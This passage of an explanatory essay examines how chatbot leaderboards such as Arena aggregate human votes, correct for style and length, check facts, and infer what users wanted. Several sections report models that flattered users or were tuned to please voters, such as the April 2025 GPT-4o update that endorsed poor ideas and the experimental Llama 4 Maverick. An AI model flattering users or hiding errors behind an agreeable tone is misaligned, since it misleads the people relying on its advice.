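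Khalaf and colleagues use a maximal lottery, which assigns each model a probability. It sets the probabilities so that no rival wins more than half of the votes, on average, against a model drawn using them. A model that beats all the others gets a probability of 100%. In the three-way cycle, each model gets a third. Near-copies share the original's probability, so a company gains nothing by entering more versions.

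Because this lottery uses pooled votes, a small change in the mix of groups can reverse its choice. In the two-group example, it would always choose A with a 60/40 mix of the groups and always choose B with a 50/50 mix. Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximize the result in the worst-off group. For A and B, the robust lottery uses A 43% of the time and B 57%. It wins at least 33% of the votes in either group against either model. A alone could guarantee only 10%, and B alone 20%.

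With Arena votes divided into four groups by language, the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Those four models could serve as a top tier. But a lottery is a crude way to serve users, since someone who wants depth would still get the three-sentence model 43% of the time. The evaluator also has to decide in advance which groups to protect.

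### Giving large minorities a place in the list

The pluralistic leaderboard doesn't need named groups. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) begins with two imaginary populations that vote on six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten groups of equal size rank the models in different orders, but everyone puts a, b or c first and f fourth.

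Both populations give the same result for every pair, with the earlier letter winning 60% to 40%, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f for both. A top three of a, b and c suits the second population, but in the first it offers 40% of people only the three models they like least. No method that uses only the totals for each pair can tell the two populations apart. A method would also need to know which votes came from the same person, and Arena's records only partly include that information.

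Haghtalab and colleagues adopt a condition called local stability to avoid shutting out large groups. A list of k models is locally stable if, for each model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first population, a top three of a, b and c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which is above the one-third limit. A list of a, b and f passes because it includes everyone's favourite.

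Their procedure builds such a list in rounds. In each round, sampled users compare models, and the procedure picks a few models that represent many of the users well. It then sets aside the users they represent well and chooses the next models for the rest. To get a full ranking, it makes lists of growing size, such as one, two, four and eight models, and joins them.

A simulation tested this with the 20 leading models in Arena's 2025 data. Each of the 20 largest prompt categories represented a group of users, and individual users' preferences varied around their category's ranking. When users in a category were very similar, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed the condition for both the top four and the top five models. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with the most variation it never failed. The new procedures met the condition in every case.

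The pooled ranking did fairly well here too, failing at one or two list lengths. The simulated users were also an assumption, since a person who asks about both cooking and code would belong to two groups at once, and a real group might cut across every category.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simulated results. At one setting, it allows about 19/k of users to prefer a model outside a list of k models. For a top ten, that is 190%, so the guarantee rules nothing out, and the one for full rankings is four times looser. The procedure also requires many comparisons from each user, with the number growing roughly in proportion to the length of the list, and each pair must be chosen based on earlier answers. But Arena's voters averaged fewer than three votes each in early 2024. The analysis also assumes that people always vote according to a fixed order of preference, whereas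 in one small test people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time.

### When one ranking is enough

A pooled ranking is easy to read, uses every vote, and works well if the same model wins in most groups. If one model beats every rival in every group, it comes first in any mix of groups, and the robust lottery also chooses it every time. The high correlations for topics such as home maintenance suggest that many users would lose little by reading only the overall list.

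A minority can reverse the order if it is large enough and disagrees strongly enough. A group's margin is how far its preference is from 50%, in percentage points. In the example, people in a hurry favour A by 30 points and people who want depth favour B by 40. B comes first if the smaller group's margin, multiplied by its share of the voters, is greater than the same product for the larger group.

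| Larger group / smaller group | How many times stronger the smaller group's margin must be to reverse the order |
|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 1.5 |
| 80% / 20% | 4 |
| 90% / 10% | 9 |

A keeps its lead in the 60/40 mix because 40 is only 1.33 times 30. If a tenth of users differ from the rest, they will rarely change which model comes first, but the pooled ranking can still be badly wrong for them. How much this matters depends on how strongly they prefer B. Following the pooled ranking to A makes little difference if 52% of the group would choose B, but if 90% would, the group gets the less suitable reply nine times in ten.

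Separate rankings are also useful only when the differences are large enough to detect. Two models with about 4,300 votes each have margins of about ±10 points each, so the pooled ranking can separate them once one wins about 52% of the comparisons. In a category with a tenth of those votes, the margin for the gap between them grows to about ±45 points, and one model has to win more than 56%. For weaker preferences, the pooled ranking is probably the better guide, unless there is other evidence that the category is different. A 90% to 10% preference would be clear from 30 votes if someone had recorded which voters wanted depth.

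## What do voters reward when the objective is unstated?

Voters on Arena have no answer key, and many have only a loose idea of what they want. They can run a short program or notice that an itinerary repeats a day, but they often can't check a date, a dose or a point of law, because people tend to ask about things they don't already know. They can easily see which reply is longer, tidier or friendlier, and which one agrees with them.

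LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 article on the tone of replies, gives the example of a user who asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. One model answered, with emojis, that it was James Dean. It added that the dog had ridden in Dean's Porsche and outlived him, and cited a biography and magazine archives. The answer is almost certainly wrong, since William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*, kept Dobermans. A voter who knew this would reject the reply, but others might think it better researched than one that gave only Shatner's name.

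Votes are harder to interpret when the objective is vague. A student who types "Explain inflation" the night before an exam can tell which reply helps. Someone who types it only to try out the site doesn't need either reply, and may pick the one that seems to have taken more effort. Votes on requests for an opinion are even harder to interpret. A person who asks whether their business plan is sound may want criticism or encouragement, and may not know which until they read the replies. If they choose the reply that praises the plan, whether the plan deserved it can't be determined from the vote.

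Some of what voters notice is outside the text. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival voting site where Scale AI corrects scores for loading time as well as for length and formatting.

### How style control works

Arena's main answer to this problem is style control, which LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced in August 2024. It adds the visible differences between two replies to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes:

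P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB + γz)))

z = (length of A's reply − length of B's reply) / (length of A's reply + length of B's reply)

The fit estimates γ (gamma), the effect of length on votes, along with the models' scores. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang measure length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They divide the difference in length between two replies by their total length because a 20-token difference hardly matters between replies of 500 and 520 tokens, where z is 0.02, but is large between replies of 20 and 40, where z is 0.33. They treat headings, lists and bold type in a similar way.

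Suppose A wins 57% of its votes against B, a lead of 0.28 on the θ scale, and A's replies are three times as long, so z is 0.5. If the votes on the whole site give a γ of 0.5, length accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of that 0.28. Removing the effect of length shrinks A's lead from 49 points to about 6. The formula predicts that voters would choose A about 51% of the time if both replies were equally long.

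The effect of length can be estimated because most models write the longer reply in some pairs and the shorter one in others, so the fit can compare how they do in each case. If a model always wrote three times as much as its opponent, it would be impossible to tell from the votes on its replies whether people liked their length or their content. The size of the correction would then depend entirely on how voters treated length in other models' replies.

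In the first results, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On the prompts that Arena classed as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

In 2025 LMArena added emojis and tone to the formula. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. A positive coefficient means that the feature helps a reply to win, with the models' scores and the other features held constant:

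| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold type | 0.014 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

Length affects votes about eight times as much as any kind of formatting. Researchers usually measure variables in standard deviations (a typical amount of variation) when they want to compare coefficients. If that is the unit here, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 55.9% of votes between equally rated models. That advantage equals 41 rating points, more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text ranking in October 2026.

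Tone looks far more important in the raw votes than in this table. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time, or by about 98 points. But the raw figure also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany tone, since newer and stronger models may also be more cheerful. Length and formatting explain part of the difference too. When LMArena removed them from the formula, the coefficient for very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042.

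Surprisingly, very negative replies beat merely negative ones 64.8% of the time, and they beat neutral ones slightly more often than not. LMArena's sample replies may explain why. The very negative sample bluntly but correctly tells a user that nobody has ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The negative one lectures the user about the wording of a riddle, then wrongly says that a girl with one sister has seven sisters. If these samples are typical, voters may have punished the mistake more than the tone. However, very negative replies are probably rare, so the figure may be noisy.

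### When detail is part of the quality

A long reply may win because it is better. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that writes out its steps on a reasoning problem, which makes the reply longer and the answer more likely to be right. The fit can't separate these two effects, so γ includes some of the value of the reasoning, and style control then removes that value from the scores of the models that provide it. Layout can also make a reply better. For example, numbered steps are easier to follow than a paragraph when someone is repairing a tap.

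The adjustment may therefore remove too much, but it can also remove too little, because it covers only the features that someone has counted. It misses confident wording, compliments and invented sources, except as far as they affect length or tone.

A single γ also averages over people who want opposite things. Length helps with readers who want depth and hurts with readers in a hurry, so the average could be near zero. Style control would then change almost nothing, even if length decided most of the votes. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025 Arena switched its search ranking back to the plain Bradley-Terry formula because it had noticed that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat.

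Even a perfectly estimated style-controlled score only predicts which model would win if the replies were alike in length and layout, and real replies often aren't. A user who wants a short answer isn't helped by knowing that a long-winded model would be excellent if it wrote less. Raw votes from other people in a hurry would be more useful to that user.

Li and colleagues wanted to run trials that randomly vary how long or how heavily formatted a reply is. Such a trial could show how length affects votes when the content stays the same. The evaluator would still have to decide whether a reader who prefers a longer explanation is making a mistake.

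### Two models that pleased people too well

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which placed it second. The version on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was different from the one Meta had released. Three days later, Arena said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, promised to tighten its rules and added the released version, which came in 32nd.

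The two versions had the same name and the same origin, so the 30 places between them mostly reflect how Meta tuned them for conversation. LMArena's analysis of tone supports this: once the formula accounted for tone and emojis, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Visitors did prefer the experimental version, but 1417 is not a score for the model that people could download, nor is it evidence that the model could solve harder problems.

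OpenAI had a related problem that month. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later said that it had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Tests before release had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

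A thumbs-up is much like an Arena vote on a single reply. It records that a person was pleased, but not why, and they give it before they can find out whether the advice was any good. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may press the button at once and regret it months later. Training magnifies this kind of error, because a model that learns from millions of voters who are each slightly too fond of praise will flatter everyone, while a single such voter misjudges only one pair of replies.

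### Testing many versions in private

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names and publishes scores only for models that reach the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, argued that this favours large companies. It counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. A company that releases only the highest-scoring of many versions benefits from luck as well as quality, because that version is likely to be one that voters happened to favour.

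The size of this effect depends on how many votes each version gets. Suppose a company tests 50 identical copies of a model, with 3,000 votes each. Judging by the margins on Arena's list, each score would have a margin of about ±12 points, and the highest-scoring copy would be rated about 14 points too high. With 300 votes each, it would be rated about 43 points too high.

Arena disputed several of the paper's claims in a detailed reply:

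| Claim, as Arena summarises it | Arena's answer |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add more than 100 points | The figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive |
| The same model can get substantially different scores | The scores in the example, 1069 and 1054, have overlapping margins of error |
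| Large companies get special treatment | Any company can test as many versions as capacity allows. Cohere itself tested nine in early 2025 |
| Open models make up 8.8% of the ranking | They make up 40.9%. The paper left out models such as Llama and Gemma |
| Training on Arena data can improve results by 112% | This result is from Arena-Hard, which has 500 fixed prompts and a model judge |

Arena is right that a simulation with an invented spread is weak evidence of the real gain, and its own estimate of 11 points is close to the rough calculation above. But 11 points matter in a crowded list, where they separated third place from tenth in late November 2026. Arena's answer about special treatment is weaker, because letting everyone test 50 versions mostly helps companies that can afford to build that many. Arena-Hard involves no human votes, but its prompts come from Arena users, so the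 result suggests that a developer can train a model to suit the kind of prompt people type there.

In its reply, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten models at once, until 2,000 votes had come in after the release. On 18 September 2025 it announced a broader rule, which labels any model that was tested anonymously "preliminary" until it has enough votes from after its release.

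New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a company that has learned from private tests what voters like, because new voters will mostly like the same things. Contamination of a fixed question set is easier to detect, because a model that has memorised the answers will do worse on new questions. A model tuned to sound warm and thorough will keep winning with new prompts and new voters, so an evaluator who suspects that its tone hides mistakes has to check the replies for them.

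### Arena's separate check of facts

Arena began to do this in 2026, when it added a factuality measure to its text and search rankings. Arena describes the method in five steps:

1. It draws a random sample of battles.
2. It splits each reply into single claims and keeps those that someone could verify on the web.
3. Search agents, which are language models that look things up, estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena corrects these estimates using claims that it has already verified.
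4. The reply with the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.
5. Arena fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to the votes and the factuality results together, giving factuality a weight of 25%.

Arena checks factual claims, such as that a president is 82 years old, but not opinions, such as that the president is doing a good job. If only one of two replies contains claims that Arena can check, that reply ties when the claims are true overall and loses when they are false. A model therefore can't lose on factuality by declining to answer, but it will lose votes, so Arena combines factuality with votes.

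Arena has checked more than two million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In the text battles, replies averaged five claims each, and 87% of all claims were true. If errors fell at random, about half of all replies with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in bad replies, so the real share is likely lower, but voters must still see false claims often.

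Voters seem to give little weight to factual accuracy. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's preference score and its factuality score, and most of the models that voters like best lose points when factuality counts for more. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level. Preference scores have risen over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's main models also became steadily more factual. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 models from 2025.

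Voters may still care about truth even though the correlation is weak, because the best-liked models may all be accurate enough that their remaining errors are hard to spot. Arena's checkers are also stricter than most readers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the process "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason for not setting the weight at 100%.

Under averaging, a reply with 90 true claims out of 100 scores the same as one with nine out of ten, even though it contains ten times as much information and ten times as many errors. A wrong date in a footnote also counts as much as a wrong dose. For the Swiss itinerary, the measure would count the rail tour's mistake about the Jungfraujoch but not the repeated days in the car tour, because a plan for Thursday is not a claim about the world. It would not count flattery either, since praise for a business plan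 is an opinion.

The method is optional on Arena's site, and the main ranking still uses votes alone. It sets aside the unstated objective and checks for something nearly every user would want. Arena presents it as a more direct remedy than style control, because it checks for the errors that an attractive style might hide, without adjusting for the style itself.

### Popular models and capable models

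If voters mostly rewarded ability, the order on Arena should resemble the order on fixed tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many such tests into one score. On this index Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, a score of 155.55, with a range from 152.3 to 163.1. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports much higher scores for three newer models. The table sets them beside the text rankings that IT之家 published for mid-October 2026 and, for GPT-5.6 Sol, that Mehr News (2026) published for August:

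| Model | Capabilities Index | Arena text score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 1494 or lower | Below 10th |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 1501 ± 6 | 6th |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 1482 (August) | 18th (August) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 156 | 1504 ± 3 | 3rd |

Arena added GPT-6 Astra to the text ranking on 11 September. A month later, Astra was outside the top ten, so it had at most 1494 points, the tenth model's score. On the Capabilities Index, Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 is nearly twice the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

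Opus 4.6 had 79,415 votes in October, and its score was 1504 in August and 1503 in late November, so its place is not due to luck. Voters don't simply favour Anthropic either, since the newer Claude Opus 4.8 was only 30th in late November, with 1482 points, according to IT之家. The gaps are small, however. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 22 points, which means it would win about 53% of their comparisons.

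Everyday prompts may be too easy to show which model is stronger. If two models both answer a question about a recipe correctly, the vote depends on something else. Suppose, using invented win rates, that a more capable model wins 80% of votes on hard prompts and a more likeable model wins 55% on all the others. The capable model wins overall only if more than about 14% of prompts are hard. When Arena introduced a category for expert-level prompts in November 2025, 5.5% of all prompts qualified. At that share, the capable model would win 47% of the votes and trail by about 21 rating points. It would win comfortably under Arena's looser category of hard prompts, which covers about a third of the total, but the example shows how a large difference in ability could disappear in a ranking like this.

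Other Arena rankings support this explanation. In the October ranking for building web pages, where voters can see whether a page works, GPT-6 Astra was second with 1786 points, while Opus 4.6 was outside the top ten, which ended at 1674. Claude Opus 4.8, too, did better on longer tasks than on text. It was tenth in Arena's ranking of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), which also uses signals such as repeated attempts and user complaints. But difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because Astra and Opus 4.6 were about level in the coding category of the text ranking, with 1542 ± 12 and 1550 ± 6.

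Easy prompts could explain a tie but not the older model's lead, so voters must like something about that model. Length and layout are unlikely to be the reason. Arena treated dropping style control from its search ranking as an exception, so its text ranking probably already adjusts for style. Controlling for style also moved Claude models up in 2024 and 2025. Flattery is a more likely explanation, since it was one of the main reasons Opus 4.6 did so badly on whole conversations in *EUDAIMONIA*. Arena's factuality results also fit this explanation, since Claude models tended to do worse when accuracy counted for more.

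The remaining possibility is that Opus 4.6 is better at something the tests don't measure, such as guessing what a user meant, choosing a suitable level of detail, or writing good prose. Most of the tests in an index like Epoch's have answer keys, and scoring a mathematics problem against a key doesn't measure any of these skills. The votes can't separate them from flattery, because a reply that suits a worried user may look like one that merely soothes them.

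Easy prompts probably explain most of the small gaps between the top scores, and a mixture of charm and real skill decides the models' order. An evaluator could learn more by having an editor rewrite Opus 4.6's replies in Astra's style and Astra's in Opus 4.6's, without changing the facts or advice, and then collecting new votes. If Opus 4.6 kept its lead, people would be voting for its content, but if Astra's rewritten replies took the lead, they would be voting for Opus 4.6's style.

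## How can an evaluator find out what the user wanted?

A vote for Opus 4.6 over Astra doesn't reveal whether the voter wanted a correct answer, a short one or some sympathy. An evaluator who needs to know can ask the person who wrote the prompt, describe an invented user to the judges, or read what the real user typed next. For the Swiss itinerary, these sources might produce the following:

| Source | What the evaluator might learn | Main weakness |
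|---|---|---|
| Prompt author | "We have a toddler and no car" | The author may not have decided yet, and may miss factual errors |
| Added context | A family on a medium budget who like the outdoors | This family could have sent the prompt, but someone else did |
| Later behaviour | "Zermatt is too expensive" | Many users never write again, and the message is about one model's reply |

### Asking the prompt's author

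Arena asks the people who write the prompts to judge the answers, because they know what they wanted. Third-party annotators have to guess, as they did with "Pretend you are a postgresql server". But knowing a prompt's purpose doesn't help users spot a wrong date, so Chiang and colleagues compared Arena's votes with experts' judgements.

Chatbot Arena compared its users' votes with expert judgments on 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who saw the prompts and replies without the models' names. They spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking the facts with a search engine and choosing the better reply. Voters agreed with the experts in 73–83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79–90%.

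These rates look high, but GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever judged them. It won 76–81% according to the voters and about 83–89% according to the experts. Two judges who favour one model that often will usually agree even if they ignore the replies in front of them. The table compares the actual agreement with the agreement these win rates would produce by chance:

| Who is compared | Llama battles: actual | Llama battles: by chance | GPT-3.5 battles: actual | GPT-3.5 battles: by chance |
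|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The chance figures are rough because they ignore ties, and the measured agreement rates have margins of error of at least about ±7 points. Even so, voters agreed with an expert clearly more often than chance in only one of the four comparisons. The check supports Arena's ranking of these models, since voters and experts both put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead. But it is weak evidence that a single vote is right, and evenly matched models would have been a harder test.

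Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a correct answer. They think voters agreed less with the experts mainly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That is plausible, but the experts were also judging other people's prompts. They had all been told to check facts, while each voter had their own purpose. A traveller might choose the itinerary with the boat trip despite its mistake about the Jungfraujoch, and an expert might reject it for that mistake. Both choices are reasonable, and we can't tell from the data how many of the disagreements are like this.

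An evaluator could ask prompt authors to write a sentence about their purpose before they see any replies, then show that sentence to half of the experts. If that half agreed with the authors more often than the other half did, the difference would show how much the purpose left out of the prompt matters. Asking after the authors vote is easier, but they may then give a reason that fits the choice they have already made. Asking beforehand may miss preferences they haven't discovered yet. For example, a couple who haven't seen an itinerary may not know that they dislike changing hotels.

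### Comparisons inside people's own chats

Even the person who wrote a prompt can't say what it was for if they only wanted to try out the site. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to test the latest models.

Scale AI tries to avoid this on its rival site, Showdown, by interrupting conversations people are already having. Users chat with a model of their choice on ChatLab, Scale's chat service, which occasionally shows them a second reply to compare. Scale AI's text ranking lists roughly 7,400 to 23,800 votes per model. Arena's scores would have margins of about ±5 to ±8 points with that many votes.

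*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu et al., 2026) describes the version for spoken prompts. Fewer than 5% of these prompts lead to a comparison, and the service skips greetings, acknowledgements and anything shorter than five seconds. In each comparison, the user's current model and one other model respond to what the user has just said. More than half of the comparisons come after the first turn, and some come after the 20th. About 40% of the prompts are small talk and 33% are open questions, while each kind of technical task makes up less than 3%.

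When both replies are spoken, users might recognise their current model by its voice, so the service gives that model a new voice for the comparison. This seems to work, since whether a model was the user's current one had almost no effect on the votes. To keep other factors from affecting the vote, the service also pairs voices of the same gender and plays neither reply until both models have started to answer.

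People voting on spoken replies can also mark whether the losing model misheard them, gave an insufficient answer or sounded worse, and they can choose more than one reason. Early in a conversation, mishearing was the main reason for losing. From the 11th turn on, a larger share of losses came from the content of the answer. A vote without reasons would not distinguish these failures, and a test made up of opening messages would mostly measure how well the models recognize speech.

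Gosai and colleagues link mishearing to short prompts and weak reasoning to long ones, but there are other possible explanations. A model that mishears one word may be able to work it out from ten earlier turns. Also, people whose model keeps mishearing them will often give up before the 11th turn, so the conversations that last that long would come disproportionately from people the models understand well.

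People reward appearance even when they have a real purpose. When users spoke their prompts and read the replies, formatting influenced their votes more than any other feature that Gosai and colleagues controlled for. Votes late in a conversation are also harder to explain because, as Arena notes, they may reflect earlier decisions or intermediate results. The last reply may therefore get credit or blame for something that happened several turns before.

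### Describing an invented user

Third-party judges would not have to guess if they were told who was asking. Malaviya and colleagues tested this with the 1,881 prompts that three language models had all classified as needing more context. The models wrote follow-up questions for each prompt, with several possible answers to each. For example, "Is coffee good for you?" might lead to a question about high blood pressure. The researchers kept the questions that all three models considered important, about nine per prompt. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers described a consistent user.

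The researchers also asked 251 people to check the questions and answers for 154 of the prompts. For about 76% of the questions, most of the people who saw the question considered it important. They found about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete.

The main experiment compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it. In the third, both did. Three people judged each of 100 prompts for every pair and setting, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Five model judges covered all 1,881 prompts, and no model judged a pair that included it.

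The researchers measured agreement as the share of judges who gave the most popular answer. A prompt scored 100% if all three judges gave the same answer and 67% if two did. It scored 33% if one judge chose each reply and the third called a tie. Three judges choosing at random among these three answers would average 63%, and more if they rarely called ties.

| Pair | People: no context | People: judges only | People: judges and models | Model judges: no context | Model judges: judges only | Model judges: judges and models |
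|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Context raised agreement among people by about 3 to 9 points, but only the largest of the six increases, for Claude and Llama with context given to everyone, was statistically significant. Context raised agreement among the model judges by about 3 to 11 points, and all six increases were significant, partly because the model judgments covered nearly 19 times as many prompts.

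For GPT-4o and Gemini, the published figures imply that all three people agreed on 30 of the 100 prompts without context and on 37 when everyone had it. The number of prompts on which they gave three different answers fell from 18 to 9. So context reduced disagreement, but at least one person still disagreed with the others on most prompts.

Some of this improvement may come from the procedure rather than the context itself. In the settings with context, people had to check each reply against every follow-up answer before giving an overall preference, whereas in the first setting they could decide at once. Checking replies against a list may make people read more carefully, even if the facts on the list add little. An evaluator could test this by giving people who see no context a list of general points to check.

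The reasons people gave also changed. With context, the share of judgements based on style, tone, length or similar features fell by about 5 to 7 percentage points. GPT-4o sorted the reasons into categories, so this figure depends on how it classified them.

### Why the winner changed

With context, GPT-4o overtook Gemini. The table shows how often each model won by majority vote, leaving out prompts without a majority:

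| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | People: tie | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini | Model judges: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 11% | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 9% | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Judges and models | 53% | 33% | 14% | 68% | 32% | 0% |

Between the first row and the last, the judges learned more about the user and the models wrote different replies. The middle row separates the effects of these two changes, because the models answered the bare prompt there, as in the first row.

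When only the judges had the context about the user, GPT-4o's share among human judges rose by less than one point, and Gemini still led. GPT-4o's share rose another 12 points when the models wrote new replies with the same context, so on these figures the new replies accounted for nearly all the change among human judges. Among model judges, giving the judges the context raised GPT-4o's share by about 15 points, and the new replies raised it by 14 more.

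Giving context only to the judges never changed which model was ahead when the judges were people, but it changed the leader in all three pairs when the judges were models, although Claude and Llama had been almost level to begin with. When the models being compared also received the context, people preferred Gemma to Jamba by 49% to 34%, after previously preferring Jamba by 54% to 39%. People preferred Claude to Llama throughout.

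Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check whether each reply meets the stated preferences, so they pick a winner even when the replies differ only slightly. People more often call a tie if both replies suit the user well enough. If that is right, context makes model judges more consistent partly because it gives them specific criteria to check instead of an open question.

The results for people are uncertain because so few prompts had a majority. The rows for GPT-4o and Gemini cover 82, 93 and 91 prompts. Gemini's 47 wins to GPT-4o's 38 in the middle row could easily be chance. GPT-4o's 48 wins to 30 in the last row are stronger evidence, but two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20.

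The best setting also depends on which user the evaluator has in mind. Someone who sends only the Basel prompt gets the model's default plan, so the first two settings are closer to their experience. The third setting measures how well a model follows about nine stated preferences. That is useful for a product that asks questions first or remembers earlier chats, but a model could do very well in this setting and still be bad at guessing what a one-line prompt leaves out.

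### Whose context is it?

GPT-4o invented the context, so the real user may have had a different objective. If it gives the Swiss trip an economy budget and a group of friends, the itinerary with cheap hostels should be preferred. That result is correct for those travellers but doesn't help a couple on their honeymoon. The human check showed that most of the answers were realistic, but it didn't show how often real users would give them.

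Each of the 1,881 prompts has only one invented user, and GPT-4o selected all of them. If GPT-4o tends to select a particular kind of user, the average over all the prompts will still favour replies that suit that kind of user. GPT-4o was also one of the models compared in one of the pairs, and it may follow preferences more easily when it selected them itself. That can't explain all of the gains, since Gemma also gained when it received context that GPT-4o had selected.

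Rating the same reply for several invented users can show whom it suits. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's default replies would be to different people. The ratings were higher for people with a basic knowledge of the subject than for experts. They were also higher for Western readers, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

Such ratings correlated with people's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, with 25 prompts for each, so the finding about income is tentative. In another test, GPT-4o was told which kind of user it was writing for, and its success varied most with the length and detail that the user wanted.

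The follow-up questions may be more useful than the invented answers. An evaluator could ask people who are actually planning a trip the three questions about budget, activities and company, then show their answers to the judges. This would cost more, but the context would describe the person the reply is meant to help.

### Reading the next message

People often reveal what they wanted after a model has misunderstood them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use a classification of such messages from earlier work. Here it is applied to the car tour that repeats two of its days:

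| Kind of feedback | What the traveller might write |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Plan five different days in Switzerland by train, starting in Basel" |
| Pointing out an error | "Day four is the same as day one" |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "We don't have a car, so use trains" |
| Asking for missing information | "How much would this cost?" |
| Praise | "Perfect, thanks!" |

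The first four count as negative feedback, but these messages are easy to misread. The question about cost may mean that the plan was incomplete, or that the traveller liked it and has moved on to booking. Liu and colleagues don't count ordinary follow-up questions and new requests as feedback, so someone has to decide whether the cost question is one of those. Thanks may just be politeness. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because a person who leaves after one reply may have got what they needed or given up.

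Developers hope to use the feedback in users' messages to improve models, but Liu and colleagues argued that this feedback is a noisy signal. They had a large model rewrite replies with and without the user's feedback, and a reward model gave higher scores to the versions written without it.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that the feedback was useful and the scoring was at fault. They started with 500 hard prompts, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and damaged a good reply to each in four ways. For example, they changed a database command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. They then asked two models to improve the damaged replies, with and without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix the mistake. They also had the models improve 1,000 replies from real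 conversations, with and without the feedback users had actually written.

| Model revising the reply | Damaged replies: no feedback | Damaged replies: with feedback | Real conversations: no feedback | Real conversations: with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% fixed | 95.6% fixed | 70% fixed | 89% fixed |
| Qwen3-8B, a small model | 42.7% fixed | 77.9% fixed | 26% fixed | 53% fixed |

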